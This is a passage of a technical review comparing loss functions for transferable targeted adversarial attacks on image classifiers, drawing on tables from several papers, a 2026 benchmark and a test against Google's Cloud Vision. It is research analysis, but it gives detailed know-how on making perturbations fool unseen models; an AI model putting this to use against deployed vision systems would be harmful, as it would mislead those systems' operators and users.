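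Both parts of Po+Trip are also unaffected by the overall scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles all the margins but leaves u and the cosines unchanged, so widening the margins this way does not lower the loss. This fits another result in *Logit Margin Matters*, where the margin under Po+Trip levelled off much as it did under cross-entropy, only slightly later.

### Which results separate the explanations

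Several results fit every explanation, so they can't distinguish between them. Cross-entropy starts level with the logit loss and falls behind as the surrogate becomes confident. By then its gradient is shrinking, its downward push is moving to the surrogate's new runner-up, and the margin is about to level off. Raising the temperature helps, but it simultaneously keeps the gradient from shrinking so soon, spreads the downward push over more rivals and allows a larger margin.

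Very high temperatures are more informative. With T = 100 and 1,000 classes, cross-entropy has almost the same direction as the logit loss but only about a hundredth of its gradient. *Logit Margin Matters* reports these targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps:

| Attack loss | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 |
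| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 |

At T = 100, the weight on the target's logit is about 0.01 in size throughout the attack, the same as in ordinary cross-entropy when pₜ is 0.99. A gradient this small did no harm at T = 100, as the paper's remarks on the sign step would suggest. The test doesn't cover a gradient that shrinks during the attack, which could still matter if the momentum were not normalised. However, the momentum formula that Zhao and colleagues print normalises each gradient. If their experiments followed it, cross-entropy stalled even though every step counted equally.

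The CW loss provides a second test of whether a shrinking gradient causes the stall. Its two weights stay at full size while the attack continues, so its gradient on the logits never shrinks. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that the logit loss beat it by a wide margin at every setting of κ and with the cap removed. Early in the attack, CW did even worse than cross-entropy. They suggest that pushing down other classes is unnecessary and interferes with raising the target's logit. This explanation concerns the gradient's direction, and it explains the result better than their main argument, which concerns the gradient's size.

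The same result is hard to explain with the margin account, because the CW loss measures the target's lead over the highest-scoring other label. If a larger lead on the surrogate were all that mattered, CW should transfer well. CW may not have produced a large lead within 300 steps, but neither paper plots its margin.

Pushing down rivals isn't always harmful. Cross-entropy at T = 5 still puts some extra weight on the stronger rivals, yet it beat the logit loss by 6 points in the table. Its target logit seems to have climbed less, since the scale of that plot ends at 120 instead of 175, so the highest logit did not give the best transfer. The order was reversed with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, where the success rate was 6.9% at T = 5 and 11.6% with the logit loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* adds that the logit loss does nothing to hold down the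 true class's logit, which may rise along with the target's and harm transfer.

Liu and colleagues compared many ways of transforming the image during the attack, such as resizing it, while keeping the loss the same. Within one method, settings that produced larger gradients often transferred better, but across methods, average gradient size was only weakly correlated with transfer, so it is a poor guide to which attacks will succeed.

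They also found that the specialised losses fail without any such transformation, and attribute this to overfitting. To measure it, they listed each image's 100 nearest neighbours among 1,000 images, once using the surrogate's features and once using the victim's. More overlap between the two lists means that the models represent the images more similarly. Without transformations, the attack quickly reduced this overlap.

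*Logit Margin Matters* modifies cross-entropy by dividing the logits by the gap between the highest two. This keeps the target's rescaled probability below 0.73 once the target leads, so the softmax can't saturate and make the gradient vanish. Targeted attacks that use this loss still need transformations to transfer, so a vanishing gradient can't be the only obstacle. But overfitting alone doesn't explain why cross-entropy does so much worse than the logit loss when both attacks use DI.

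The gradient's direction explains more of these results than its size does. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these experiments varied only the push on the runner-up label.

### Why untargeted attacks largely escape

In an untargeted attack, the factor 1 − p_y scales the gradient and grows as the true class loses probability. The next table shows this for two classes. The lead is how far the wrong label is ahead of the true one, and the gradient is the size of the weight on either logit.

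| Lead of the wrong label | Untargeted loss | Untargeted gradient | Targeted loss | Targeted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Targeted cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, and it is already close to zero when the target label leads by 4 logits. Untargeted cross-entropy has no upper limit, and once a wrong label leads the true one by 4 logits, it rises by about 1 for each further logit of lead. Its gradient is smallest at the start, when the surrogate is confident in the true label. This rarely matters with sign steps, because they ignore the gradient's size, except on models so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

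The direction is also less of a problem in untargeted attacks. Untargeted cross-entropy always directs all of its downward push at the true class, which an accurate victim also ranks first. Some of the upward push may go to a wrong class that the victim does not favour, but the attack can still succeed because any wrong label counts.

A targeted attack has to put one class ahead of all the others on the victim, so a lead that is large enough for an untargeted attack can be far too small for a targeted one. In the earlier toy model, the victim's lead equals the surrogate's plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the target has the same lead on the surrogate over each of 20 rivals, and the noise is independent for each. With a lead of 4 logits, the target beats a given rival on the victim 84% of the time but beats all 20 only 3% of the time. With a lead of 10, the figures are 99%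 and 88%. Noise is not independent across real rivals, so the example shows the pattern rather than realistic figures.

Targeted attacks on easy labels show the transition between the two cases. *Logit Margin Matters* reports a test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate in which the target was always the class the model ranked second on the clean image. After 300 steps, success on DenseNet-121 was 81.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 92.0% at T = 5. This gap of 11 points is smaller than the 35-point gap for the targets supplied with the ImageNet-compatible images, although the two tests used different photographs. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy even beat the logit loss when the target was the second-ranked class, but it fell behind for targets ranked tenth or lower.

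## Which losses transfer best to a chosen label, and by how much?

When the attacker wants a label that the surrogate doesn't already favour, cross-entropy transfers much worse than the logit loss or RCE. Three papers measured this gap with similar set-ups and got nearly the same figures. Po+Trip transfers better than cross-entropy in some tests and worse in others. Several newer losses improve on the logit loss, but only by a few points and not on every surrogate.

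### Losses that rescale or balance the logits

*Logit Margin Matters* proposes three replacements for cross-entropy. The temperature variant divides the logits by a fixed T above 1 before computing cross-entropy. The margin variant instead divides them by the gap between the two highest logits, recomputed at every step, so it acts as an adaptive temperature.

Suppose the target's logit is 30 and its two strongest rivals have logits of 20 and 18. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 88% of its downward push on the stronger rival and 12% on the weaker one. The margin variant divides the logits by the target's lead of 10, which gives 3.0, 2.0 and 1.8, and the split becomes 55% to 45%. As the target's lead grows, the attack spreads its push more evenly and over more rivals.

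The angle variant drops cross-entropy altogether. Ignoring a small constant, the target's logit is

zₜ = ‖wₜ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θ

where φ and wₜ are again the last layer's input features and its weights for the target, and θ is the angle between them. The attacker minimises −cos θ. The logit loss also falls if the attack makes φ longer without turning it towards wₜ, but this raises every positive logit in the same proportion and so doesn't change which class leads. The angle variant gives no credit for it.

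*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* argues that the logit loss lets the true class's logit rise, and proposes a balanced logit loss that accounts for both the target's logit and the true class's. CW also suppresses one class besides the target, but it chooses whichever non-target class has the highest logit at each step. The paper also proposes the logit transformation described earlier, which can be combined with different losses, such as cross-entropy or Po+Trip.

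### One surrogate, three papers

Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss on the ImageNet-compatible images, with their supplied target labels. Every attack used MI, DI and TI, with a budget of 16 levels and 300 steps of 2 levels each. *Logit Margin Matters* reused their code and settings and averaged five runs. Zhang and colleagues used 200 steps of 4 levels and tested RCE, which should behave almost exactly like the logit loss.

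Each cell below gives the targeted success rates in percent from Zhao and colleagues, *Logit Margin Matters*, and Zhang and colleagues, in that order. The last column covers the logit loss for the first two papers and RCE for the third.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss or RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.6 / 42.7 / 38.2 | 54.7 / 54.8 / 55.3 | 72.5 / 71.8 / 70.2 |
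| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.4 / 29.1 / 26.5 | 34.4 / 34.7 / 37.2 | 62.7 / 62.4 / 59.8 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.1 / 4.6 / 3.4 | 5.9 / 7.8 / 6.7 | 9.4 / 10.9 / 9.3 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.4 / 18.4 / 15.7 | 14.7 / 15.0 / 17.8 | 43.7 / 43.5 / 45.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 10.9 / 10.9 / 10.9 | 7.7 / 8.6 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 37.8 / 39.8 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 3.5 / 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.8 / 3.3 | 7.6 / 7.5 / 8.9 |

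The logit loss or RCE has the highest success rate in every row of every paper, between 1.7 and 3.7 times that of cross-entropy. The three papers use the same images and two share code, so they aren't three independent tests. Still, Zhang and colleagues chose their own step size, number of steps and loss, and their figures are within a few points of the others.

Po+Trip is less consistent. It beats cross-entropy in all three papers when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. With DenseNet-121, it mostly does worse than cross-entropy in the first two papers and roughly the same in the third.

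VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are poor surrogates whichever loss is used. Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.1% with cross-entropy and 13.2% with the logit loss when transferring from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success never exceeded 5.3% on any victim. They suspect that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because of their skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. Over all twelve pairs of networks, success averaged about 10% for cross-entropy, 11% for Po+Trip and 23% for the logit loss.

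Success rates on the surrogate do not show these differences in transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, RCE transferred best even though it did slightly worse on the surrogate, ResNet-50, where it produced the chosen label for 98.9% of images, compared with 100% for cross-entropy and Po+Trip.

RCE also brought the target closest to first place on average. On Inception-v3, the target's average rank among 1,000 classes was 246 with cross-entropy, 215 with Po+Trip and 157 with RCE. On DenseNet-121, the averages were 22, 14 and 4.5.

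### Where CW fits in

Zhang and colleagues also tested CW with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. These are the success rates with MI, DI and TI:

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | CW | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 38.3 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 27.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 8.9 |

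On all five victim models, CW has more than double the success rate of cross-entropy and is second only to RCE. Its average success rate is about 22% lower than RCE's in relative terms.

This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the logit loss beats CW at every setting of κ. Raising κ helped CW up to a point and then hurt, and removing the cap worked about as well as the best κ. Their appendix shows these results only as curves, but an earlier version of the paper describes CW as "20% worse" on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, without specifying whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the logit loss's rate. If the figure refers to 300 steps, CW's success rate averaged about 28% on the first reading and 39% on the second, compared with 26% for cross-entropy.

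CW's success complicates the explanation of why cross-entropy stalls. At very low temperatures, the direction of cross-entropy's gradient approaches that of CW's. If only direction mattered, success should keep falling as T falls and be lowest for CW. But from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, *Logit Margin Matters* reports 18.4% for cross-entropy at T = 1 and 6.2% at T = 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues got 38.3% with CW. A shrinking gradient may therefore do some harm after all, perhaps through rounding, or through momentum if the code doesn't normalise each gradient as the printed formula does. The cross-entropy and CW results come from different papers, so settling this would require testing both losses in the same code.

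### How short runs hide the differences

Earlier work on targeted transfer mostly stopped after 20 steps or fewer, a habit that came from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues recorded success after 20, 100 and 300 steps:

| Surrogate → victim | Attack loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
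| | Po+Trip | 18.8 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| | Logit loss | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| | Po+Trip | 10.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| | Logit loss | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |

Averaged over all twelve pairs of networks, the logit loss led cross-entropy by about 2 points after 20 steps and 13 points after 300. Researchers who stopped at 20 steps could reasonably have concluded that the choice of loss hardly mattered. Po+Trip gains almost nothing after step 100, while the logit loss still improves slightly.

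At 2 levels per step, a pixel value can reach the limit of 16 after eight steps. Most of the progress after that must come from changing which pixels go up and which go down, rather than from using more of the budget.

Zhao and colleagues argue that limiting the steps is also unrealistic, since nothing stops an attacker from running more of them. On one graphics card, 300 steps took them about three seconds per image.

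Short runs can also exaggerate differences between losses. In *Logit Margin Matters*, targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 had a success rate of 38.9% with the angle variant and 33.3% with the temperature variant (T = 5) after 20 steps. After 300 steps, the rates were 77.2% and 77.8%.

### What the newer losses add to the logit loss

The next table gives the results from *Logit Margin Matters* after 300 steps. The last column averages over the twelve pairs of different networks among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

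| Attack loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Average, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 18.4 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Po+Trip | 54.8 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 43.5 | 13.9 | 22.4 |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 22.9 |
| Temperature, T = 10 | 77.0 | 49.3 | 11.7 | 23.7 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 47.2 | 14.5 | 24.0 |
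| Angle | 77.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 | 21.6 |
| T = 5 with angle | 82.4 | 61.9 | 2.3 | 25.7 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss adds 13 points to the average, while switching from the logit loss to the best single variant adds less than 2 more. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, however, the variants gain about 4 to 6 points over the logit loss in these columns, which is more than chance would explain on 1,000 images. Most differences among the variants are too small to rank them.

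Combining T = 5 with the angle variant improves transfer the most, especially with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, where success on ResNet-50 rises from 43.5% with the logit loss to 61.9%. The same combination almost fails when VGG-16 is the surrogate. The angle variant alone also does no better than Po+Trip with VGG-16, and the paper does not establish why.

With the temperature variant alone, success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 peaks around T = 5 and falls to 74.3% at T = 20. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, it keeps rising, from 0.3% at T = 1 to 13.8% at T = 20. Very high temperatures imitate the logit loss, so attacks from VGG-16 seem to need something close to that loss, while attacks from the other two models benefit from some extra pressure on the highest-scoring competing classes.

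An attacker can't tune T on the victim, but can tune it on other models of their own. The margin variant doesn't require tuning T, and it is the only single variant that beats the logit loss on average without doing worse when VGG-16 is the source model.

### Targets that the surrogate considers unlikely

Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank on the original image from second to last, and *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Success rates in percent were:

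| Attack loss | Source | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Zhao and colleagues | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Cross-entropy | *Logit Margin Matters* | 77.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Po+Trip | Zhao and colleagues | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 38.2 |
| Logit loss | Zhao and colleagues | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
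| Logit loss | *Logit Margin Matters* | 83.7 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 52.4 |
| Temperature, T = 10 | *Logit Margin Matters* | 89.0 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| Margin | *Logit Margin Matters* | 87.4 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 23.0 |
| Angle | *Logit Margin Matters* | 92.4 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 66.3 |

Attacks with every loss succeed less often as the target label moves down the model's ranking of classes, but success falls far more with cross-entropy than with the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues consider tests on high-ranked targets, the easy case, misleading because they make cross-entropy look like the strongest of their three attacks.

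The two papers' results differ by at most 2 points for the logit loss but by 12 to 23 points for cross-entropy. The figures from Zhao and colleagues are more plausible. If the supplied labels are unrelated to the images' content, their average rank should be about 500, so success for the 500th class should be close to success in the main experiment. Zhao and colleagues report 43.1% for the 500th class and 42.6% in the main experiment, while *Logit Margin Matters* reports 23.7% and 42.7%.

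The margin variant has the same problem, with 51.6% here and 76.5% in the main experiment, while the results for the other losses match closely. The paper concludes that the margin variant works badly for low-ranked targets, but a difference in set-up that affected only some of the rows could have produced the same figures. Both papers support the claim that the logit loss is much better than cross-entropy for unlikely targets, but they don't settle whether it is better by a factor of two or seven for the least likely one.

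### Several surrogates at once

Attacking several surrogate models together usually improves transfer because a perturbation that works on all of them can't depend on the peculiarities of one. It can also reduce the effect of the choice of loss, depending on how similar the victim is to the surrogates.

Zhao and colleagues first used the usual test, holding out each of six Inception and ResNet networks in turn as the victim, so the surrogates always included its close relatives. After 20 steps, success averaged 51.6% for cross-entropy, 56.8% for Po+Trip and 57.8% for the logit loss. After 100 steps, the averages were 87.7%, 84.4% and 88.1%, so Po+Trip had fallen behind cross-entropy and the logit loss had lost almost all of its lead. With ResNet-101 as the victim, cross-entropy had the highest success rate, at 93.2% compared with 91.4% for the logit loss.

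They then used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, computing perturbations on three and testing on the fourth. No surrogate now had an architecture closely related to the victim's, which is more realistic because an attacker rarely knows the victim's architecture. The logit loss again did much better than the other losses, and Po+Trip did worse than cross-entropy on some victims. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated this test and found that Po+Trip did worst and that the T = 5 and margin variants did better than the logit loss.

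Zhang and colleagues measured what a second surrogate adds. Each cell gives success with ResNet-50 alone, followed by success with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together:

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26.5 → 54.9 | 37.2 → 48.7 | 59.8 → 81.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3 → 66.6 | 53.7 → 65.5 | 74.0 → 86.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.6 → 23.5 | 14.8 → 24.2 | 27.5 → 50.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.4 → 14.9 | 6.7 → 14.9 | 9.3 → 30.7 |

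On three of the four victims, all but Inception-v3, RCE with one surrogate succeeded more often than cross-entropy with two. Changing the loss therefore helped more there than adding a second surrogate, and it requires no extra computation.

Po+Trip gained the least from the second surrogate on every victim. With one surrogate it was 11 points ahead of cross-entropy on VGG-16, and with two it was 6 points behind. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own tests. In the earlier version of their paper, they suggested that settings tuned for one kind of ensemble may not suit another, which is a simpler explanation than overshooting.

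The reversal appears again in a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, with vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (image classifiers that use neither convolution nor attention) as victims. The ResNet-50 surrogate was adversarially trained. On the transformer ViT-B/16, attacks using one surrogate had success rates of 3% with cross-entropy, 23% with Po+Trip and 28% with RCE. With an ensemble, the rates were 42%, 39% and 49%. All rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images, so the three-point gap between cross-entropy and Po+Trip with the ensemble could be chance. RCE had the highest success rate on all four victims, both with one surrogate and with the ensemble.

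### Fewer classes, and a commercial service

On small images, Po+Trip was worse than cross-entropy throughout. Zhang and colleagues attacked four victims from ResNet-50 with MI only:

| Dataset and victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 93.4 | 71.1 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2 | 68.7 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 95.5 | 79.8 | 98.0 |
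| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 15.3 | 14.4 | 20.7 |

RCE led by only 1 to 3 points with ten classes and by 4 to 11 points with a hundred. With ten classes, cross-entropy already succeeds on around nine images in ten, so there is little room for improvement. The target class also has to outscore only eight classes besides the true one, which makes a targeted attack more like an untargeted one.

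Zhao and colleagues also tested Google's image-recognition service, Cloud Vision, on perturbed versions of 100 photographs that it had originally labelled correctly. They computed the perturbations on all four of their networks with 300 steps. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence score of at least 50%. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list, which is easier than making the target the top label.

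The target label appeared in the list for 7 images with cross-entropy, 8 with Po+Trip and 18 with the logit loss. The same targeted perturbations removed the correct label from the list for 51, 44 and 51 images respectively. Compared with cross-entropy, the logit loss more than doubled targeted success but left untargeted success unchanged.

*Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen images. The target label appeared for 16 images with the logit loss, 15 with T = 5, 12 with the margin variant and 5 with cross-entropy. The sample is too small to rank the first three. The logit loss is probably better than cross-entropy, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

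### When the rest of the attack changes

All of these comparisons depend on the techniques used alongside the loss. Without MI, DI and TI, Zhang and colleagues' attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded on 0.5% of images with cross-entropy, 1.6% with Po+Trip and 3.9% with RCE. RCE has the largest relative advantage here, but an attacker would gain little from it. Zhao and colleagues found that DI contributes most of the improvement, while MI or TI alone barely helps a targeted attack. They attribute this to DI randomly resizing the image anew at every step, which keeps the attack from fitting one view of it.

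A stronger transformation raises success much further, and changing the loss then adds less. Object-based diverse input (ODI) draws the perturbed image onto a random three-dimensional object, such as a pillow or a book, before each gradient computation, and normally uses the logit loss. In *Logit Margin Matters*, ODI with that loss achieved 67.4% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, while DI with the same loss reached 10.9% on that victim. Replacing the logit loss in ODI raised the average over nine victims from 53.4% to 55.5% with T = 5 and to 57.2% with the margin variant. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the margin variant was slightly worse than the logit loss.

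The loss made a bigger difference when *Logit Margin Matters* trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations for a given target directly instead of optimising each image. The original method, TTP, trains its generator to match the surrogate's outputs on perturbed images to its outputs on real images of the target class. Its success rate averaged 79.7% on four unseen victims, compared with 76.0% for ordinary cross-entropy and 90.2% for cross-entropy at a temperature of T = 5. Ordinary cross-entropy was much less of a handicap here than in the 300-step attacks, but raising the temperature still increased success by 14.2 points.

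The order of the losses changes when the perturbation has no size limit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and leaving out MI. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Po+Trip had a success rate of 88.1%, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss and 69.3% for cross-entropy. On VGG-16 the logit loss led again, with 74.2% to 67.8% for Po+Trip and 54.1% for cross-entropy. The resulting images no longer resemble photographs, so these results are more useful for comparing losses than for assessing realistic attacks.

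The logit loss also does better when a perturbation must transfer to new images instead of a new model. Zhao and colleagues computed one perturbation per target on a uniform grey image and added it to all 1,000 photographs. With cross-entropy, these perturbations made VGG-16 predict the target for 20.1% of images, compared with 65.9% with the logit loss. On ResNet-50, the rates were 9.2% and 22.8%.

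### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark of targeted attacks includes three losses computed on the model's output. They call the method from *Logit Margin Matters* "Logit margin". Their averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, as one of thirteen models, so the last column gives the average without it. Five of the other twelve models are defences, on which these attacks mostly score zero.

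| Attack loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Logit margin | 56.5 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 11.0 |

Averaged over the benchmark's models other than the surrogate, ResNet-50, the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often as Po+Trip. Including ResNet-50 hides much of this difference because Po+Trip has a 100% success rate on it. The benchmark's averages therefore contradict the statement in its text that Po+Trip improves on the standard logit-based losses.

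The logit loss's low success on the surrogate is surprising, because both it and cross-entropy succeeded almost perfectly there in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Its success is also far below their 62.7% on VGG-16, but about twice their 9.4% on Inception-v3. The benchmark uses smaller images and shorter steps, but those changes alone seem unlikely to make an attack fail on more than 40% of images on the surrogate, whose gradients it uses. An implementation difference is more likely, but Wang and colleagues give no explanation.

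The benchmark has no row for plain cross-entropy, so it can't confirm the largest difference in the other papers. Its closest entry is self-universality, which combines cross-entropy for the target with a term that makes the features of the whole image and a random crop alike. It fooled the surrogate every time but had an average success rate of 3.4% on the other twelve models. Everywhere, a recent attack that splits the image into many small regions and attacks them together, averaged 36.4%. Wang and colleagues class both as input transformations, and they warn against comparing attacks across categories because an attacker can combine attacks from different categories. Everywhere's lead therefore shows only that a better choice of input can matter more than any of the replacements for the logit loss, not that the loss is unimportant.

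The benchmark agrees with the earlier papers on one point, that the logit loss transfers better than Po+Trip. The logit loss won on all seven undefended victims in the benchmark, and for all twelve pairs of networks after 300 steps in both Zhao and colleagues' experiments and *Logit Margin Matters*. RCE also beat Po+Trip on every unseen ImageNet model when Zhang and colleagues used MI, DI and TI. Whether Po+Trip beats cross-entropy depends on the surrogate, the dataset and the number of steps.

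## Do losses on internal features transfer better than losses on the output?

Nearly all the losses compared so far use only the surrogate's logits, but an attacker can also compute a loss on an intermediate layer. These layers produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A feature loss measures how a perturbation changes one of these maps, written f_k(x) for layer k. The update rules stay the same.

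The main argument for feature losses is that classifiers' internal features may be more alike than their decision boundaries. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that different networks recognise an object by similar features, but that each also relies on "noisy" features of its own, because training favours any signal that improves accuracy. An attack on the output disturbs both kinds, and disturbing the surrogate's own features doesn't help against the victim. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) adds that the pixel budget limits the change in the image but not in the features. The budget doesn't directly limit the change in the logits either, so this argument doesn't favour features over the output.

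However, a feature loss is less directly tied to the attack goal, because a perturbation can change a feature map greatly without changing the predicted label. In tests by Wang, Guo and colleagues with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM with cross-entropy fooled the surrogate on 99.3% of images, while a loss that moved the features as far as possible from their original values fooled it on only 77.0%. The attacker also has to choose a layer and decide how much weight to give each feature, without being able to test either choice on the victim.

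### ILA: enlarging an existing feature change

The intermediate-level attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues takes its direction from an ordinary attack. The attacker first runs, for example, ten steps of I-FGSM with cross-entropy and gets an altered image x′. The resulting feature change, Δ′ = f_k(x′) − f_k(x), serves as a guide. The attacker then returns to the clean image and looks for a new altered image x″ that maximises

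Δ″ · Δ′, where Δ″ = f_k(x″) − f_k(x)

The length of Δ′ is fixed, so this amounts to making Δ″ reach as far as possible in the direction of Δ′. Suppose that a layer has only two features and the starting attack changed them by (3, 4). The table compares three invented candidates for the new change:

| New feature change | Total length | Length along the guide |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
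| (12, 1) | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| (14, 3) | 14.3 | 10.8 |

A loss that measures only total length ranks (12, 1) above (6, 8), while ILA ranks (6, 8) higher. But ILA ranks (14, 3) above both, although that change points 41 degrees away from the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, find that such deviations can weaken the attack. Their method, ILPD, replaces the two stages with one that aims for both a large feature change and an effective direction. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of ILA with separate terms for length and direction. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it lowered the victims' accuracy by only about one more point, and its extra setting needed tuning for each model.

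ILA's loss contains no class label. The classification loss affects it only through the guide, and with sign steps only the guide's direction matters. Huang and colleagues tested several starting attacks on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The next table gives the victims' accuracy in percent, so lower means a stronger attack. Each cell gives accuracy under the starting attack alone, then under ILA guided by a half-length run of that attack.

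| Starting attack | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.4 → 27.5 | 45.8 → 27.7 | 58.6 → 35.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8 → 30.6 | 35.1 → 30.4 | 45.1 → 37.7 |
| CW attack | 85.4 → 41.7 | 84.4 → 41.7 | 90.6 → 57.3 |
| DeepFool | 87.4 → 43.7 | 89.1 → 43.8 | 89.3 → 50.7 |

ILA strengthened every attack, most of all the two that look for small perturbations. Much of the gain for those two probably comes from using the full perturbation budget. The starting attack still mattered: after ILA, SENet-18's accuracy was 27.5% with I-FGSM as the guide and 41.7% with the CW attack. These attacks differ in more than their losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-entropy versus the CW loss. Without ILA, MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM, but I-FGSM was the better guide on all three victims.

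### Which layer to attack

Huang and colleagues choose the layer using only the surrogate. They run ILA at each layer and measure how much larger the feature change at that layer is than under the starting attack. They then pick the last layer at which this increase peaks. For ResNet-18, the rule selects the third of its four main blocks, which was also the best choice for all three victims. For GoogLeNet, with I-FGSM as the starting attack, it selects a layer that left the victims at most 1.3 points more accurate than the best layer did.

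Choosing the layer by success on the surrogate, ResNet-18, would have favoured the fourth block over the third. With I-FGSM as the guide, ILA reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.8% using the fourth block and to 7.6% using the third, but the attack using the third block transferred better.

Huang and colleagues explain the optimal layer by opposing effects. In later layers, I-FGSM's feature changes more closely resembled those of a perturbation that fools several models at once, so I-FGSM is a better guide there. The surrogate's decision boundary also becomes straighter as fewer nonlinear steps remain, which suits a loss that pushes in one fixed direction. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's boundary is probably straighter than the boundary that different models share, so ILA fits the surrogate too closely. In support of this, transfer deteriorated less in the late layers when they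 added layers with nonlinear steps near the end of the network than when they added purely linear ones.

In the alignment measurement, an ordinary attack's changes resembled those of a multi-model attack more and more closely towards the end of the network. This complicates the argument for features, because if intermediate features simply transferred better than outputs, the resemblance should have been closest in the middle.

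ILA also allows a fairly clean comparison between features and outputs. If the attacker applies it to the last layer, f_k(x) is the list of logits, and ILA becomes an ordinary output loss whose weights are the logit changes from the starting attack. With the same guide and number of steps, ILA transferred better when applied to ResNet-18's third block than to its logits, so using an intermediate layer helped in this case, at least compared with an output loss with these weights.

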